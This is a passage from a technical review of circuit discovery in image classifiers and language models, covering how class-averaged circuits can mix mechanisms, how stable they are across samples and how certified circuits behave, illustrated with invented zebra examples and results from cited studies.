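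Zhang's circuits consist of nodes, with no explicit edges. Each model has 74,160 nodes, mostly single neurons and single dimensions of a layer's input or output, so they are much smaller than Vi-CD's. Each node has a switch and takes its average value when switched off. Training sets the switches so that the circuit reproduces the full model's decision on whether an image belongs to the class, and it penalizes every node left on. Half of the images come from other classes, so a circuit that accepts every image would fail.

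To compare circuits fairly, Zhang matched them by how well they agreed with their own full model, measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the circuit and the model agree on 85% of the images and would agree on 50% by chance, then κ = (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7, close to the average in the study.

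Pruning changed how the weights were organised but did not make the circuits simpler or more separate. Zhang divided the weights of each MLP into clusters and measured how much more cleanly the clusters separated than those of shuffled weights. This score rose from 0.27 in the unpruned model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. Across 100 classes, the average circuit took up 15.0% of the nodes in the unpruned model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned ones. Nodes that appeared in at least 90 of the 100 class circuits made up 2.7% of the unpruned model, and pruning slightly raised this share.

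An earlier version of the study counted edges instead, and found that circuits were 2.5 times smaller after pruning removed 70% of the weights. But as Zhang pointed out then, a model with fewer weights has fewer edges to put into any circuit. The same circuits used a larger share of the nodes, 42% compared with 29% before pruning, so whether pruning makes circuits smaller depends on whether one counts edges or nodes.

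Zhang also compared circuit size with other measures of interpretability: how well single neurons and SAE features separate the classes, how many classes they respond to, and how well heatmaps identify the pixels that matter. Changes in circuit size after pruning were almost unrelated to changes in these measures, with no correlation stronger than 0.15 across the 100 classes. A class whose circuit shrank did not reliably get clearer features or better heatmaps, as it should have if all the measures captured the same thing.

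In the unpruned model, circuit size correlated strongly (about 0.7 in absolute value) with how confident the model was about a class, and classes with larger circuits tended to lose more accuracy when Zhang removed 90% of the weights. Circuit size may therefore reflect how difficult a class is for the model more than how easily a person could understand the computation. It also depends on details of the search, such as the order of the training images. In one comparison on 20 classes, the circuits of a heavily pruned model were larger than the unpruned model's by 1.5 percentage points when the images were shuffled, and by 6.1 points when all images of the class came first.

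### Sufficient, specific and readable circuits

People who report a class circuit may be claiming that it is sufficient, specific or readable. A circuit is sufficient if the model still gives the right label when only the circuit is active. It is specific if it matters more for its own class than for others. It is readable if a person can work out from it how the model recognises the class. None of these properties implies the others. The whole model, for example, is sufficient for "zebra" but neither specific to zebras nor readable.

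The evidence for sufficiency is good. Vi-CD's circuits keep nearly all of the accuracy on photographs of the class, and Zhang's circuits reproduce most of the model's decisions on a mixture of classes. But a circuit can be sufficient without being the one the model uses. Zhang showed this by training circuits to classify images of an unrelated class as the target class. These circuits reached 92.9% accuracy on new images with 19% of the nodes, although the full model doesn't follow this rule. With random labels, accuracy stayed near chance. A search that can switch thousands of nodes on and off can apparently build a new classifier out of the model's parts, so Zhang trained the main circuits on the model's decisions instead of the labels.

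Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found the same problem in small language models. The real task was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence containing a name. In a nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes. Drori also cites earlier studies in which similar searches found circuits that performed well on vision tasks in untrained models with random weights.

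So few nodes can be enough partly because layer normalisation rescales the activations to a standard size. If most nodes are off, this amplifies the few that remain, so they can have an effect that required many nodes in the full model. When Zhang prevented this rescaling, circuits trained on the labels in the unpruned model lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy. The rescaling probably affects Vi-CD less, since it replaces the removed activations with ones from a realistic photograph, which should keep the total at about its normal size. Vi-CD also tests edges one at a time instead of training thousands of switches together. But it chooses edges by their effect on the class logit, so a high accuracy afterwards is partly a result of the selection.

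The best evidence that circuits are specific to their class comes from a repair experiment. Zhang removed 70% of DeiT-III's weights without retraining, which damaged accuracy on many classes, and then restored only the removed weights inside one class's circuit. These were 3.6% of the weights in the model's layers, yet restoring them undid about 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the circuits of other classes undid at most 42%, and restoring random sets of nodes undid at most 22%. The number of images wrongly assigned to the class hardly rose, so the repair did not just push every image towards that label. Accuracy on the other classes also improved by about 4 percentage points, so part of the circuit is useful to them too.

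How specific a circuit looks also depends on the task it is trained to perform. When Zhang trained circuits to choose among all 1,000 labels instead of deciding between one class and the rest, the nodes common to nearly all circuits rose from 2.7% of the unpruned model to 11.9%. Zhang also changed other details of the search, so the task may not account for the whole difference. Either kind of circuit could be called "the circuit for zebra", but much of the larger one may be general machinery for recognising objects.

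For Vi-CD, Żukowska and colleagues tested the specificity of OpenCLIP's weapon circuits on a benchmark where the model has to find the right caption for a harmless picture among others with inserted words about danger. Without intervention, a manipulated caption ranked near the top for 11.7% of the pictures. Suppressing danger-related signals along the edges of the rifle circuit lowered this to 4.9%, compared with 8.8% for the same treatment of random edges, so the rifle circuit concentrates information about danger. But the revolver and assault rifle circuits worked nearly as well, so the experiment shows specificity to weapons rather than to rifles. A circuit for an unrelated class would have been a stricter control than random edges, since in Zhang's experiment other classes' circuits also did better than random nodes.

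None of this makes the circuits readable, because neither Vi-CD's edges nor Zhang's nodes are labelled with their roles. Inspecting each component afterwards to find its role can mislead, as Drori's circuits show. They were small enough for Drori to explain step by step, but in one of them an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, while the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit and in the full model.

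An explanation based on such a circuit can make wrong predictions. Drori searched 100 times for a circuit for a simplified IOI task, using only sentences whose two names differed in gender. Of the 77 circuits that did well on these sentences, many almost always chose the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. These circuits apparently used a shortcut, such as choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Drori exposed this with sentences whose two names had the same gender, but a similar test is much harder to set up with photographs of a class.

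## Why does averaging over a class mix different mechanisms?

A class circuit is a single circuit meant to describe how the model recognises many photographs of the same class. Combining the photographs makes sense if the model recognises them all in the same way. But if it recognises some zebras by their stripes and others by their outline, the combined circuit may describe neither method. The search cannot tell these cases apart because it combines the photographs before anyone looks at how they differ.

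### The averaging step

Gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG first compute an attribution score s(e; x) for each edge e on each image x. The score estimates how much the edge contributes to the class logit on that image. The method then averages the scores over the N images of the class,

s̄(e) = [s(e; x₁) + s(e; x₂) + … + s(e; x_N)] / N,

ranks the edges by the result and keeps the top ones. Researchers usually keep as few edges as they need to reach a target, typically a faithfulness of at least 80%.

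In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao point out that this procedure assumes the model processes every example in the same way. The procedure never tests this assumption and can't return two circuits if it is false. Other search methods have the same limitation. Vi-CD keeps or removes each edge for all 128 photographs of a class at once, and Zhang trains one set of switches per class.

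Averaging an edge's scores over a class removes quirks of individual photographs, but it can also hide whether the edge matters for all of the images or only some. An edge that scores 1 on half of the images and 0 on the rest has the same average as an edge that scores 0.5 on all of them, even though the first edge may belong to a mechanism that only half of the images trigger.

### An invented example

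Suppose, with made-up numbers, a classifier recognises 100 photographs of zebras in two ways. For 60 close-ups, it uses route A, which depends on the stripes. For 40 photographs of distant herds, in which the stripes blur, it uses route B, which depends on the animals' outlines. Four edges in the network matter.

| Edge | What it carries | Score on the 60 close-ups | Score on the 40 herds | Average |
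|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Stripes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| b | Outlines | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| c | Signs of any animal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| d | Texture | +0.8 | −1.2 | 0 |

Edge d has a positive score on close-ups, where most of the texture is stripes, and a negative one on herds, where most of it is grass.

If we keep three edges, the circuit consists of a, b and c. The model never uses all three on the same photograph, since it doesn't need b for close-ups or a for herds. But the circuit would list the same edges if it did, so a reader could easily conclude that the model combines stripes with outlines, when in fact it uses one or the other.

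If we keep only two edges, they are a and c, and route B loses the edge that sets it apart. A faithfulness target offers some protection against this, because a circuit that failed on all 40 herd images would keep only 60% of the accuracy. But if herd images made up 15% of the class, a circuit could fail on all of them and still pass an 80% target.

Edge d disappears in both cases because 0.6 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 1.2 are both 0.48 and cancel out. Yet it has the largest effect on the herds and the second largest on the close-ups. Averaging the absolute values of the scores, as Syed and colleagues did for EAP, avoids the cancellation and puts d first with 0.96. But the top three edges are then d, a and c, so b drops out, and the ranking no longer shows that d helps on some photographs and hurts on others.

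The cancellation can even make the three-edge circuit look perfect. If the scores add up and the empty circuit scores 0, the full model scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.2 on close-ups and 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.2 on herds, which averages to 1.4 over the class. The circuit scores 1.4 on every photograph, so its average is also 1.4 and its faithfulness is exactly 1, even though its score is 0.8 too low on every close-up and 1.2 too high on every herd.

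### Two tasks in one dataset

Testing whether real searches mix mechanisms like this requires a dataset known to contain more than one. Rai and colleagues made such datasets by combining language tasks. One task was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. For example, if box D holds the medicine and box C the rose, the answer for box D is "medicine". They first found a circuit for each task alone and tested it on the other. Then they replaced half of the 600 examples with examples of the other task and searched again. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges as ranked by EAP-IG. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

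| Examples used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one, so the addition circuit was useless for entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit was nearly useless for addition. The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's two scores might think the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

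The edges suggest that the mixed circuit mostly combines the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% also appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. This resembles the three-edge circuit in the zebra example, with some shared edges and two sets that serve different inputs.

Patching every edge directly gave a similar result, which suggests that the gradient estimates were not the cause. Rai and colleagues could do this only on GPT-2 small, using IOI and a task in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The IOI circuit scored 0.14 on the list task, and the list circuit scored −0.15 on IOI. The mixed circuit scored 0.46 on the list task and 0.84 on IOI.

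The search doesn't always keep both mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues used the cruder EAP on the mixture of addition and entity binding, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. It had in effect dropped entity binding, even though half of the examples came from that task. They claim only that mixing can happen unnoticed.

They also varied the proportions. In GPT-2 small, a circuit from the repeated lists alone was worse than useless on IOI. Once IOI made up 30% of the examples, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit. So a mechanism's edges can enter the circuit even when it serves less than half of the dataset. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a circuit that covers the whole class, but it also means that a fairly small subgroup can contribute edges that most of the images don't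 use.

### Why high faithfulness doesn't reveal a mixture

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit's edges are enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on the test inputs. A circuit that contains two mechanisms is enough for both kinds of input, because it includes the edges required for each. The edges that aren't required for a particular input do little harm, and the formula doesn't penalise the circuit for including them. The full model is the extreme case, since it has a faithfulness of 1 on every input, however many mechanisms it contains.

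Limiting a circuit's size should make mixtures less likely, but the limits in use are generous. Llama has roughly a million edges in this kind of graph, so 5% of them is about 50,000, enough for several mechanisms. The class circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found have at most about 200 edges, but these edges don't distinguish between the heads of a layer. A single edge could therefore serve both routes, in which case the list of edges wouldn't reveal the mixture.

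Testing a circuit on held-out images doesn't solve the problem if those images come from the same mixture as the ones used to find it. New zebra photographs would again include close-ups and herds, and the combined circuit would handle both. It is more informative to find a circuit on one subgroup and measure its faithfulness on another.

### Variants of a single task

The mixed datasets show what a search can do, but not that it matters in practice, because nobody would give addition and entity binding the same label. For a more realistic case, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks. Some IOI sentences had three people instead of two, some were in the passive voice, and some replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". In one set of entity-binding variants, the prompts listed eight objects in boxes and differed only in which of the eight the question was about.

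For two variants i and j of the same task, they found a circuit on each and computed the shortfall

Δ(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j),

where f(C_i, D_j) is the faithfulness of the circuit found on variant i when they test it on examples of variant j. If j's own circuit scores 0.90 and i's scores 0.40, the shortfall is 0.50. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test examples, which was typically about 0.06.

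Of 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions. In 86 pairs, one circuit worked on the other variant but not the reverse, and in 7 pairs neither did. The 86 one-way pairs don't necessarily use different mechanisms, because the circuit for one variant may contain the circuit for the other plus some extra parts. The seven failures in both directions are much better evidence of different mechanisms. Four of them came from IOI, including the change from first names to "Person X", which few people would count as a different task. None came from addition or the repeated lists, so a surface change doesn't always change the mechanism.

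The drop can be large even in one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another language model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although the text format and the kind of answer were the same. Researchers can also vary position within a list at will, whereas the corresponding differences among photographs of zebras are mostly unknown.

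Comparing the edges of two circuits is a poor substitute for the transfer test. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. The last two groups behaved very differently but had almost the same overlap. If circuits for two subgroups of a class shared about half of their edges, that would be weak evidence on whether the subgroups use the same mechanism.

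A single input can also use several routes in a circuit. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that the language model Pythia 1B has at least two routes for the same kind of IOI sentence, one through early layers and one through later ones. If a single sentence uses both, a circuit that contains both describes that sentence correctly. In the zebra example, different photographs use different routes. Telling these cases apart requires checking which routes each input uses, and averaging over the class removes that information.

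### How similar are the circuits of same-class images?

For image classifiers, the evidence comes from comparing circuits for single images. As *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found, two images of the same class share more of their most important features in the later layers than in the earlier ones. The researchers measured the overlap with the Dice score

Dice(A, B) = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

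With 100 features in each set, the score is the fraction that both images have in common, so 30 shared features give 0.30. They found the same trend in a ViT trained on class labels, in CLIP, trained on images with captions, and in DINOv2, trained without labels. They conclude that similar images converge on shared representations in the deeper layers.

In the late layers, the same features matter for many images of a class, so their scores stay high when averaged over the class. In the early layers, different images rely more on different features, so averaging lowers their scores. Suppose an early feature scores 0.9 on 10 out of 100 images and 0 on the rest, and a late feature scores 0.3 on all 100. The averages are 0.09 and 0.30. A method that ranks features from all layers in one list would place the late feature higher, although the early one matters three times as much for the ten images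 that use it.

An averaged circuit may therefore show the end of the computation better than the beginning. It might include a zebra feature that raises the zebra logit, which is not very informative, and leave out many of the ways the model computes that feature from pixels. A search that keeps a fixed number of features in every layer would still return some early features, but these early features would come from different images and might never be active together.

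These results don't establish that the model uses different mechanisms for images of the same class. The late layers should converge either way, because every correctly classified zebra must produce a high zebra logit. The early layers should also differ whenever the pictures do. A close-up in bright sun and a herd at dusk contain different colours and edges, but the model could still apply the same procedure to both. Similarly, in IOI, "Mary" and "Anna" presumably activate different features although the same heads copy both names. Active features show what the model detected in an image, so they can differ between two images even if the model processed both through the same steps.

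The score is also an average over pairs of images. If every pair of zebra photographs has an overlap of 0.3, the average is 0.3, which would fit a single mechanism with some variation. The average is also about 0.3 if the photographs fall into two equally large groups, with an overlap of 0.6 within a group and 0 between the groups, which would fit two mechanisms. Distinguishing these cases requires the scores for individual pairs.

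### Subgroups within an image class

The obvious next step is to repeat the transfer test with photographs by dividing a class into subgroups, finding a circuit for each and testing it on the others. No such test seems to have been published for circuits within an image class. Related research on neurons and heatmaps makes mixtures of mechanisms plausible.

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, show two images that Inception-v3, a convolutional network, classifies as "goldfish", one of a single fish and the other of a shoal. They ask whether the network reached both predictions by the same mechanism. Their method first looks for a small set of neurons in a layer that together contain all of the layer's information about the class output. It then groups the images by how active these neurons are.

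With four groups per class, they found a neuron that was active for one group of goldfish images and inactive for another. The examples from one group showed single fish and those from the other showed shoals. In the class "bee", a different neuron separated images of a single bee from images dominated by flowers. Neither neuron was among the most active for its class on average, so averaging activity over the class and looking only at the most active neurons would have missed both, just as the two-edge zebra circuit misses b.

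This is suggestive, but it isn't a test of circuits. A clustering method set to find four groups will return four whether or not there are four mechanisms. The network may also represent the presence of many fish without using it to classify the image as "goldfish". And the average that missed the two neurons was of activity, a simpler measure than the attribution scores used in circuit searches.

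Vu and colleagues also ran an experiment where they knew better what to expect. They trained a small network to recognise the ten handwritten digits, then trained it further to classify them only as even or odd. They expected it to keep at least five mechanisms for "even", one for each even digit. They trained a second network on even and odd from scratch, using the same images and labels. The two networks' predictions looked much alike, as did the usual explanations of those predictions. But the neurons that the method selected grouped the images by digit in the first network, and much less so in the second.

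Two networks can give the same labels to the same images and still organise a class differently inside. If that is right, the photographs alone are not enough to tell whether a network uses several mechanisms for a class. A person might see two kinds of zebra photograph that the network treats alike, or see no difference between photographs that it processes in two different ways.

*Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) comes closer to showing what the network used. The researchers built image classes from artificial subgroups, some with added textures, and made heatmaps of the regions that contributed to the prediction. In one class, the heatmap for an image from one subgroup followed the texture, while the heatmap for an image from another followed natural edges more. A network can thus rely on different evidence for the same label. But the researchers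 had built this difference into the images, and they show only one heatmap per subgroup.

Other research measures subgroups without examining how the network uses them. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) proposes four measures of how well a network separates subgroups within a class, some for single neurons and others for whole layers. It aims to relate this separation to how well the network handles new data, and the measures are meant to work without knowledge of the mechanisms behind the separation. A network could score high on all four and still classify every subgroup by the same rule.

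### When an average is enough

A class circuit arguably doesn't have to describe a single mechanism. An average still captures what the images have in common, and a combined circuit correctly identifies which parts the model uses for any zebra at all. That may be enough for someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

Editing experiments support this to some extent. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also switched off features for misleading cues, such as graffiti on freight cars, after finding those features in single images. It then measured how well the model distinguished images of the class from images that contained only the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result improved from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917. So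 a feature from one image's circuit was useful for the whole class, which would be surprising if every image had its own mechanism. But earlier research had already found a common cue in each of these classes.

Żukowska and colleagues averaged over images more directly when they defended OpenCLIP against misleading words written on pictures. At each component in the circuit for such an attack, they took the difference between the activations with and without the text and averaged it over many pictures. They then removed the resulting direction from the activations whenever it was present. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Text around the border was harder to defend against, and the defence reduced clean accuracy from 57.1% to 49.9%.

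They also tried the most typical individual difference in place of the average, and this worked too. The differences therefore probably pointed in the same direction across pictures, since opposite effects would have cancelled in the average, as they do for edge d. Such consistency is easier to get here than in a class of photographs because each pair differed only in the added text, much like the matched sentences of IOI, so they were averaging over many versions of the same change.

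An edit based on an average is riskier when an edge's effect differs between images. Someone might remove edge d as unimportant because its average score is 0. Removing it would leave the average zebra logit unchanged, but would lower the logit by 0.8 on every close-up and raise it by 1.2 on every herd image. Checking the effect on individual images would reveal this, and doesn't require knowing the mechanisms in advance.

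Averaging over a class can show an auditor what a model usually relies on, but many audits look for the exceptions. Vu and colleagues applied their method to CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Of its 1,035 positive predictions, 60.6% were correct, but the figure was 91.3% in one group of 180 and 36.7% in another group of 150. In the second group, the network's heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture instead of the lungs. This group makes up about 15% of the positive predictions, so an average over all of them could easily hide what the network was doing there.

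## Does a class circuit survive a change of images?

If a set of photographs of a class defines the task, another set from the same class may define a slightly different task. Suppose researchers find a zebra circuit using 128 photographs, then repeat the search with a new sample. If the second circuit is very different, it is hard to call either one "the circuit for zebra".

### Circuits from different samples of a class

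Żukowska and colleagues ran this test with Vi-CD. For each of the ten Imagenette classes, they searched for a circuit 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 (shared edges divided by all distinct edges in the two circuits). Two circuits of 200 edges share 150 edges at a similarity of 0.6 and about 178 at 0.8.

Pooled over the classes, 34.5% of the edges turned up in at least 90% of the searches for the same class. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable, and most of them appeared in fewer than half of the searches. This is a problem for anyone trying to explain a circuit's mechanism, because the explanation of the IOI circuit consists almost entirely of what its heads do.

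Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model. If several partly overlapping subgraphs can each perform the task, small differences between samples determine which one the search returns. They suggest treating circuit discovery as producing a distribution over plausible circuits instead of a single true one. In practice, this would mean reporting how often each edge appears.

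Redundancy may be only part of the explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample. Any search for a sparse circuit must score components on individual inputs, combine the scores over a dataset and apply a cutoff. The scores vary between inputs even with exact patching, as the paper shows for GPT-2 small on two tasks, so the combined scores depend on the sample. A tiny change in a combined score can then move an edge across the cutoff, adding it to the circuit or removing it.

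### How to certify a circuit

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this variation to decide which components to keep. Its procedure works with any search method and any kind of component.

1. Start with a set of images of one class. Delete each image at random with probability p_del.
2. Run the search on the images that are left, and note which components it selects.
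3. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000 runs), and count how often the search selects each component.
4. Choose a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Certify a component as "in" if its selection probability is above τ, and as "out" if the probability of leaving it out is above τ. All other components are undecided.
5. Build the circuit from the components certified as "in".

The count is only an estimate of the true probability, so step 4 uses a statistical test. With τ = 0.95, a component that the search selects in 955 of 1,000 runs stays undecided, because its true probability could easily be below 0.95. The test also corrects for making thousands of decisions at once, and the overall confidence is 99.9%.

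To see what the procedure removes, suppose that 3 of 50 crocodile photographs also show a bird, and that the search selects a bird neuron whenever at least one of those three remains. With p_del = 0.6, all three are deleted in 0.6³ = 22% of the runs. The search selects the neuron in the other 78%, so the neuron stays undecided. The search would select a neuron that responds to teeth in nearly all of the photographs in almost every run.

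### How many images can change

The guarantee comes from the runs in which chance deletes every image that someone has edited. Suppose someone replaces r photographs. In a fraction p_del^r of the runs all r of them are gone, and the remaining images are the same as they would have been without the edit. The edit can therefore affect at most 1 − p_del^r of the runs. A component with a selection probability above τ keeps a probability above τ − (1 − p_del^r), which is at least one half as long as p_del^r ≥ 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the certified radius,

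r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, log 0.55 / log 0.9 is 5.67, so r = 5. Any combination of up to five insertions, deletions or substitutions then can't reverse a certified decision, at the stated confidence. After five edits, a selection probability of 0.95 could fall to 0.54 at worst. After six it could fall to 0.48, and the majority of runs would leave the component out.

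*Certified Circuits* states a theorem slightly stronger than its proof supports. The theorem is that a component certified as "in" would be certified as "in" again on the edited dataset, but the proof shows only that most runs would still select it. A component whose selection probability fell from 0.95 to 0.54 would be undecided the second time, so the new circuit would leave it out.

A larger radius also requires more images. The class datasets in the main experiments have 50 photographs each, and p_del = 0.9 would leave only about five per run. Anani and colleagues therefore used p_del = 0.6 for all their main vision results, which gives r = 1. The guarantee for those circuits covers an edit to one photograph in 50. A fresh sample of 50 photographs would count as 50 edits, so the guarantee does not cover the kind of change that Żukowska and colleagues tested.

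The radius can grow with more data. Anani and colleagues certified circuits against 59 edits using 1,000 images per class, and these circuits were still more accurate than uncertified ones on every test set. With 50 images, the same radius clearly damaged the circuits. Language tasks with templates tolerate much more deletion, apparently because templated prompts are more interchangeable than photographs. In one such task, GPT-2 small has to continue a span of years. The researchers deleted 99% of 100 prompts, leaving about one per run, and the certified circuit still got every answer right.

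### Results on shifted images

Most of the vision experiments use ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The components are its 3,840 channels, each the output of one filter across the whole image. The basic search scores channels by relevance to the class and keeps the same top fraction in every layer. Anani and colleagues compared circuits from the basic search with certified ones for 100 random ImageNet classes. They set every channel outside the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on images of the class.

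They tested the circuits on the ImageNet photographs used to find them and on four shifted datasets. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers mislabel. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses, weather and surroundings, and covers only six classes. ImageNet-C contains corrupted pictures, of which they used blurred ones. ImageNet-O shows objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The table gives the best accuracy each method reached at any circuit size, and the share of channels it needed.

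| Test images | Full model | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit | Channels kept, uncertified | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

The headline figure of "up to 56%" higher accuracy is a relative gain on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 60% to 94%, or by 34 percentage points. Relative gains can mislead when the starting accuracy is low. Scoring channels by their activation instead of their relevance gave a relative gain of 84% on ImageNet-A, but accuracy rose only from 20% to 36%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, that version gained only two percentage points.

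The gains also depend on the architecture. On ViT-B/16, a base-size vision transformer, the components were 9,216 channels in the MLP outputs, and the best accuracy of certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two points. Certification therefore did little for accuracy on a transformer, the type of model that most circuit research now studies.

Averaging many runs doesn't fully explain the improvement on ResNet-101. Anani and colleagues also built circuits by majority vote from the same 1,000 runs, and these did better than circuits from the basic search but clearly worse than the certified ones. Circuit size alone doesn't explain the gain either, since each method could use its best size.

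Anani and colleagues conclude that certification suppresses spurious cues, and pictures of what the channels respond to are consistent with this. In the circuit for "African crocodile", certification kept a channel for teeth and dropped one for a bird, and accuracy rose to 94%. For "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while the undecided ones mostly responded to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists. But a spurious cue could still pass the test if it were common enough. If nearly every koala photograph in the dataset contained eucalyptus, a eucalyptus channel could pass as easily as a koala channel.

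Certified circuits were also more alike when the researchers repeated the search on the shifted images, except on ImageNet-O. When they repeated it on the same images with new random deletions, the average similarity was 0.97. This figure is not comparable to Vi-CD's 0.6 to 0.8, because the Vi-CD searches used different images each time.

Certifying a Vi-CD circuit would take a lot of computation. In the ResNet experiments, the 1,000 runs together took only about 2.4 times as long as one search, because the researchers scored each image once and reused the scores. Vi-CD's sequential search can't reuse scores this way, so it would probably have to start again in every run.

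### Better than the full model

On ImageNet-A, the full ResNet-101 gets 7% of the images right, while the certified circuits taken from it get 94%. This is a problem if the circuits are supposed to explain the model, because its mistakes are part of its behaviour and the circuits don't reproduce them.

One likely reason is that Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A network that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. Removing channels that support other classes moves the circuit toward this behavior, and the researchers report that accuracy falls in large circuits because they include competing features. The ImageNet-O result is especially hard to interpret because the pictures show none of the classes, so a high score can't mean correct recognition. Testing the crocodile circuit on photographs of alligators and lizards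 would show how much of the 94% comes from recognizing crocodiles.

### A stable circuit can contain two mechanisms

Even with a better accuracy test, a stable circuit need not describe a single mechanism. In the invented class of 60 zebra close-ups and 40 herds, the model recognises close-ups by stripes and herds by outline. With p_del = 0.6, a run keeps about 24 close-ups and 16 herds, so both routes are well represented in nearly every run. If the search averages the scores and keeps the top three edges, as before, it selects the stripe edge in every run and the outline edge in about 98% of them. Both rates are above 0.95, so the certified circuit is the same mixture of two routes that the ordinary search returned.

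Żukowska and colleagues found that Vi-CD's circuits became more alike as they raised the number of images per search from 8 to 128. They attribute this to the greater variety of images, which makes the model's pathways for the class easier to identify. But the proportions of the subgroups also vary less between larger samples, so a circuit that mixes two mechanisms would become more stable too.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish how much a language model's circuits vary between samples of the same prompts from how much they vary between phrasings of the task. They reduced the variation between samples with a variant of EAP-IG that weights the slope at each step by how much the activation changes during that step, rather than equally. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

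Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, whose circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. A search on a fixed mixture of these templates could return nearly the same circuit for every new sample, even though that circuit would combine circuits from both groups.

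Certification can also remove a real mechanism if few images use it. Suppose the search selects a component only when at least one of m particular images remains. The probability that all m disappear is p_del^m, and certification at τ = 0.95 requires this to be below 0.05. With p_del = 0.6, m must be at least 6. In a dataset of 50 photographs, a route that only five of them use therefore cannot be certified, whether it is a shortcut that relies on birds or the only way the model recognises a crocodile under water.

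A stronger guarantee makes this worse. With p_del = 0.9, the setting that protects against five edits, m has to be at least 29, more than half of the 50 photographs. This follows partly from the definition of stability, because a circuit that must survive the removal of any five images can't depend on a mechanism that only those five use. That is acceptable for someone who wants the core of a class, but an auditor looking for rare failures should inspect the undecided components instead of discarding them.

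### Different circuits can carry out one mechanism

The opposite inference fails too, since two circuits can differ and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a copying task in which the sequence A B C D … A B C should continue with D. They varied only how common the words were. Using ACDC, the method Vi-CD derives from, they extracted 75 circuits from five models.

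The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and the ones for rare words tended to be larger. But Makou and colleagues found that edges identified with only one group of words also helped on the other groups, so the differences are not good evidence that the models copy rare words in a special way. The edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. As a check, the researchers applied the same tests to small models trained on a task where a cue switches between two rules, and did detect two mechanisms.

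This supports the view that Vi-CD's varying circuits reflect redundancy, but differing circuits aren't necessarily equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found in one language model on one task using different analytic choices, such as the metric, the kind of corruption and the wording of the prompts. The circuits were functionally almost unrelated, with a Cohen's κ of 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

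For image classes, researchers could likewise keep only the edges that recur in nearly all of Vi-CD's searches for a class and measure how much accuracy remains. If accuracy barely fell, the edges that vary between searches would probably be redundant. Researchers would still need a transfer test between subgroups, such as close-ups and herds, to find out whether the recurring edges combine two mechanisms.

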